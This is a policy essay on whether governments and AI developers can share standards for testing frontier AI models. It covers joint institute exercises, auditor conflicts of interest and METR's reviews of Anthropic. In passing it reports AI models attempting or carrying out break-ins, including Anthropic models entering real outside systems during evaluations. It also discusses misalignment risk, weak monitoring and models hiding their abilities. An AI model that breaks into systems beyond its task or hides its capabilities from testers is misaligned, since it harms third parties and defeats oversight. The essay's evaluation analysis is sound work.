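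France took a more public approach with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways to shut systems down. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth.

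The signers of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but they haven't adopted a test. A company could honour the call by hiring any competent tester to use any reasonable method. The list of signers is more useful, because it shows which governments and companies might adopt a common standard if somebody wrote one. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), and the G20 includes both the United States and China.

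### Three joint testing exercises

The network's members have tested models together three times, mainly to find out what makes results differ.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, Japan, Australia; Britain for hacking |
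| July 2025 | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, France, South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |

In the first exercise, which should have been the easiest, three agencies gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, each with one right answer (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The Singaporean and American scores differed even though those two teams had used the same worked examples in their prompts.

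The teams' scores differed because of how they ran the test, not because of the model. They had set different limits on the length of its answers, and their programs picked out the final answer in different ways. After the teams shared their code and records, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Their experts had been meeting every week, which twenty private laboratories are unlikely to do for every test.

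A reading test produced a larger gap, this time because the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The British and Singaporean teams kept theirs basic, while the Americans wrote detailed ones and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The British and American teams put their margins of error at less than half a point, so chance can't explain the difference between their scores. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to the best the model can do. If the law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test. Under the 2026 guidance, the British and American teams could still both claim to have followed good practice.

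The main problem in the second exercise was marking. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), an AI model marked the answers to requests that were often harmful, and speakers of each language checked its marks. People and the AI marker disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. They often disagreed when a model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, because the AI marker treated the warning as sufficient.

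The Japanese team reported that in one set of 800 answers, people found 111 unacceptable, and the AI marker had passed 59 of them. It never failed an answer that people accepted. A laboratory that relied on the AI marker alone would have reported fewer than half of the failures and made the safeguards look much better than they were.

Human markers also disagreed. One question about disabling copyright protection got similar answers in English and French, but only the French marker thought the answer gave usable instructions. Sometimes the law differs between countries. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request to copy it was no longer a fair test of whether a model would help someone break the law. In Britain the copyright lasts until the end of 2035. Training markers would not remove that difference,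 so a standard has to specify whose law applies.

Marking became harder still when the members tested AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or moving money. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used two AI markers in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people were also unsure about some questions, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

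The hacking tests in the same exercise were more encouraging. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed on a common setup and then changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference. Making word choice more random hurt one model but not the other. The choice of test mattered most. It is also easier for software to detect a break-in than for a person to judge whether an answer is harmful, because the agent either got in or didn't.

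Laboratories still can't ignore these settings. The two models in this exercise gained almost nothing from token budgets above a million, but newer models in AISI's later tests were still improving at 50 million. Two laboratories using different token budgets might have got the same result in 2025 and very different results a year later.

The exercises are also weaker evidence of whether laboratories agree than their number suggests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the three, although Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the last one. The United States took no part in that exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. So the second and third exercises mostly compared markers. We have good evidence that laboratories can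 disagree about simple tests, but very little on whether they would agree about the dangerous abilities that governments worry about most.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Britain and the United States avoided conflicting results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 by assessing it together and publishing a single set of findings. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computers, by 27 July. The two countries' agencies published their findings on 23 July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights, so anyone who read the assessment early had a few days' warning.

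Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, according to CAISI (2026). GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, completed 11, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the agencies could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability depends on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

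The two governments shared the work of testing the model, as supporters of shared standards hope they will. But one joint result can't show that the two agencies would have agreed if they had worked separately. Nor can their joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, since NIST describes their tests as "separate but complementary". Kimi K3 was also a politically easy case, because neither agency needed Moonshot's permission and neither government had any obvious reason to protect a Chinese company from an embarrassing result.

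### Mutual recognition in computer security

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts the results of tests done in another. Computer security has had such an agreement since 1998, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which now has about thirty member countries.

A company that makes a firewall, for example, can pay a licensed laboratory in a member country to test it against the Common Criteria, an international standard. A government body there checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept as if it were their own. Some members only accept certificates and don't issue them. Experts from other countries periodically inspect each body that issues certificates, because one careless member could undermine everyone's.

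The standard has seven levels of assurance. At level 1 the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as described, and at level 7 the maker must support its design with formal mathematical proofs. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but since a reform in 2014 they have generally recognised only levels 1 and 2. They still recognise certificates up to level 4 if experts from several countries have jointly written detailed requirements and tests for that kind of product.

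Member governments limited the arrangement to lower levels of testing because they wanted results that other laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost. At higher levels, testers study a product's design and try to attack it, so the results depend more on their skill. Makers had also often written their own lists of security claims, so two firewalls at the same level might have passed quite different tests. Governments didn't want to rely on foreign laboratories for their most sensitive systems, so a member can refuse a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. A smaller group of European countries accepted one another's higher-level certificates for smart cards, for which their laboratories had developed common methods of attack.

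AI tests divide in much the same way. Automatically marked questions resemble the lower levels, and countries could probably recognise one another's results for them fairly soon. Expert red teaming resembles the higher levels. Hacking exercises fall in between, and mutual recognition could include them if several countries wrote them together, with fixed prompts, budgets and scoring.

The laboratories would also have to test the same model regularly and explain any differences, as the three agencies did in 2024. They would need a limit on acceptable differences. If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 40 tasks and each laboratory lets it try once, luck alone could separate their scores by about 22 points. With ten tries at each task, that falls to about 7 points. The British and American reading scores differed by more than 9 points, which would have exceeded a 7-point limit.

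AI certificates would also need to name the exact model version and expire soon, as already suggested for test results. Otherwise, a government could be bound to accept an outdated foreign certificate.

### Rivalry between states

Sceptics can argue that governments won't adopt the same standard because powerful countries don't want them to. A model's hacking ability is a military asset, so a government may not want foreigners to measure it. A country with the leading companies also has little to gain from a common test that might keep their products out of other markets, and a strong reason to push for one that suits them.

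They can find plenty of evidence in American policy. The White House kept its framework from its allies, and in September 2026 it had early models withheld from Britain for 17 days. In February 2025 the United States and Britain both refused to sign an international statement on AI in Paris, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity", and Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation. Even when describing its work in the network, NIST says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

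This is a strong argument against a single worldwide standard for unreleased frontier models, but a weaker one against a standard that some countries adopt for models already on sale. China doesn't belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, yet it has adopted the criteria as a national standard. Rivals can evidently use the same method without trusting each other's certificates, which at least gives their companies one set of requirements to learn.

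Partial adoption also saves much work. If ten governments each wanted results on the same 15 models a year, they would need 150 evaluations working separately. If six of them accepted one another's results and the other four tested alone, they would need 75. Even if five of the six each repeated 10% of the shared tests as a check, the total would rise only to about 83. If only three governments shared results, the ten would still save 30 evaluations before any checks.

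Most governments do not test 15 frontier models a year, and could not. Kenya or Canada would gain results they would otherwise never have had. But they would depend on tests run by others, and when the members tested AI agents, the AI graders were less reliable in Kiswahili than in most of the other languages. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the testing. That would cost more than sharing finished results, but it would give a country some way to check whether a certificate from London or Singapore holds for its own users.

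## Whether testers hired by the companies report truthfully

A foreign test result is worth accepting only if the tester reported it honestly. Under shared standards, the tester is usually the developer or a firm it pays. That creates a conflict of interest, because a firm that fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient competitor.

A tester can please a client without lying. In a hacking test, it can stop the model at a small token budget, allow three attempts instead of ten, or score a partial break-in as a failure. Each choice makes the model look safer, and the tester could defend it. A strict standard removes some of these choices, but the tester still decides how alarming the conclusions sound.

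A little arithmetic shows when a false report pays. Let V be the profit a tester expects from a client over the coming years, and q the extra chance of losing that client after a harsh report. Let d be the chance that someone catches a false report, and P the amount the tester loses if that happens. A false report pays when

q × V > d × P

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client is worth $500,000, a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points, and a supervisor catches one false report in five. Honesty then costs the tester $250,000 on average, so a false report pays unless the penalty is above $1.25 million. Losing accreditation would cost a firm with ten such clients $5 million, which is enough to deter it, but a firm with two would lose only $1 million, which isn't. Specialists in frontier models may have only a few clients, because few companies build these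 models.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that testers respond to financial incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

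### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from that paper's main subject, a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

The state already had rules against bad auditing. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. Still, hardly anyone trusted the reports. A plant could buy one for as little as $200, less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them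 only a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 240 of them, the old system continued. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
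- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, half of them within ten days.
- In the second year, the fee also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, perhaps because auditors expected a narrow pass to attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

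Average pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their behaviour apparently depended on the terms of the job, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones was not the main reason for the improvement.

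But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all at once. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. A well-paid auditor could still take money from the plant if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Evidence from the second year suggests that pay for accuracy helped further, but the researchers did not test it separately.

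### What carries over to AI

Gujarat certified auditors, limited how long they could work for one plant, and could remove dishonest ones, yet more than a quarter of the readings were false. An AI scheme that accredits testers but lets developers choose and pay them would have much the same weakness.

AI results are harder to check, though. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. A supervisor can repeat an automatically marked AI test on the same version of the model, but chance affects the results much more. A handful of attempts, such as AISI's ten runs of each model on The Last Ones, can't separate a real difference from luck. If the true success rate is 20% and two honest testers each make 100 attempts, their results would be as far apart as 10 and 30 successes less than once in a thousand comparisons. So repeat checks can expose false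 scores, but only if both teams make many attempts.

Judgements are even harder to check. If a red team reports that it found no way past a model's safeguards, and another team later finds one, the first may have been careless or unlucky. A statement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" may be impossible to disprove for years. Paying testers for accuracy could therefore work for scores, but probably not for the conclusions that matter most about frontier models.

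The plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run their equipment more cleanly that day. A developer could likewise give a tester a safer version of its model than the one customers get. Once a model is on sale, a supervisor can buy ordinary access and repeat the test without telling the developer, much as the American car regulator buys cars from dealers. Before release, the supervisor must rely on the developer to supply the version it plans to release.

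A supervisor with many reports could also check whether suspiciously many scores fall just on the safe side of a threshold, like the false pollution readings just below the limit. That might work for thousands of products, but 15 frontier models a year are too few to show a pattern.

Honest reports may also have less effect on AI companies than they had on factories. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. Neither the British nor the American testing agency has comparable power over a developer.

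### The Boeing 737 MAX

The conflict is more direct in aviation, where the testers can be the manufacturer's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing staff examine designs and approve documents on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays and manages them. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of the certification work to these staff, eventually including the safety assessment of MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor. The crashes killed 346 people.

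In its final report, from September 2020, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

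Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with their work face fines. Before delegating decisions about a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

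Repeating Boeing's official tests might not have revealed the problem, because the damaging result was in the company's internal records. An AI developer could likewise send its tester a favourable result and withhold an earlier bad one. An outside tester would need access to internal records to find the bad result, and staff who reported it would need protection.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) ends its summary of the terms with "police yourselves". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign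 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the signers called the accord "morally binding" and that Congress may legislate later.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

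The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. In the meantime, they can describe the controls a company already has, check whether it keeps its existing public promises, and test its models with methods others have published. But they can't yet judge whether it meets its own minimum standard.

The new standards won't solve the problem in February, because each company writes its own. Suppose one company requires two outside teams to attack every model for three weeks before release, while another requires only "appropriate testing". Both could pass an audit, and the second would pass more easily. An auditor can check whether a company followed its rules. But a clean report means little to outsiders unless the contract also lets the auditor judge the rules. Customers also couldn't compare the two audits, which defeats much of the purpose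 of a shared standard.

Auditors hired early can point out vague rules before a company adopts them. But auditors who help write the rules may later have to criticise their own work. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, raises a similar concern about firms that design the controls they later review. Her main complaint in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) is that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent checks on the quality of audits.

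Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules. It argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and a requirement for accreditation would bring it customers and keep out cheaper competitors. But their argument about undercutting fits what happened in Gujarat, where the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one properly. Desai's proposals would make poor work easier to spot but would still let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

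### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best public example of what an outside reviewer can add. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier. Companies evidently publish some bad news about themselves.

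On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not have the company's wider records, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

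Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

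The review thus did not change the rating, but it changed what readers should expect from later models. If the risk is low because the safeguards are good, it may stay low when the next model comes out. If it is low only because the models are too weak to do much harm, a better model could overturn the conclusion within months. Readers could not have seen this difference in a report that gave only the rating.

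METR has also disagreed with Anthropic more openly. In May 2026, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the company's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

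The November work relied on far more access, but readers could check less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. That is much better than undisclosed editing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

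Outside review can also help before the reviewer has written anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering material for METR found more records, and a scan of these revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It might eventually have found the fourth incident without the review, but having to hand over its records made it look again.

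### How independent METR is

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

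METR's published criticism suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything confidential. As a nonprofit, METR may worry less about losing a fee than a commercial auditor would, but losing access can hurt a tester as much as losing a contract.

Anthropic gave METR stronger terms in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive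 findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but thinks the access falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

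That last rule would have mattered at Boeing. If an employee had told an outside assessor about the ten-second test and Boeing had refused to confirm it, the assessor could have reported the refusal but perhaps not the test. With access to the records, the assessor could have confirmed the result without Boeing's help.

These early reviews can't show whether commercial auditors will be as frank. METR depends on its reputation for independence, while an accounting or security firm may have other business with the same developer. There also seems to be no AI study like the one in Gujarat, in which a second team repeated a sample of paid testers' work to see how often the testers misreported.

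### The safeguards that deserve the money

The evidence most clearly favours not letting developers choose or pay their own testers. A public body or shared fund could collect the fees and assign the testers, as in the clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose. This would bring q in the earlier formula close to zero. Assignment would work best for products, because many firms could test them. It would work less well for biological weapons tests if only two firms could do them, because a developer would soon know both firms well.

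Someone other than the tester should then repeat a random share of the tests. In Gujarat, the colleges that did this were not allowed to audit the same class of plants, so they had no customers to win among them. AISI could do the same in Britain. With 48 models a year, repeating 20% would mean about ten tests, or 60 tester-weeks if each test took six (an invented figure). AISI has enough staff for that, and the work would help them stay in practice.

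Honest audits cost more than the ones they replace. The fee in Gujarat was almost twice what plants had been paying, and if repeating 20% of the readings added 20% to the cost, the total would be about 2.25 times the old price. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, basic audits of 48 AI models, with a fifth of them repeated, would cost $17 million to $35 million a year. Desai warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller firms, so the fund should charge according to a company's size or the risk of its product.

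Frontier developers need closer inspection because testers must be able to see internal records, including those of tests that went badly. Testers' contracts should deny the developer a veto and let testers tell readers what the developer removed and whether the removals affected their conclusions. At the same researchers' prices, these more thorough audits would cost at least $15 million a year for 15 frontier models.

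There are too few evaluators to do this at every company at once. If each of the six companies in the accord took in a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators in total. That is more people than Apollo had working on safety evaluation in January 2026, and possibly more than METR had. An accounting firm would have to train or hire specialists before it could judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.
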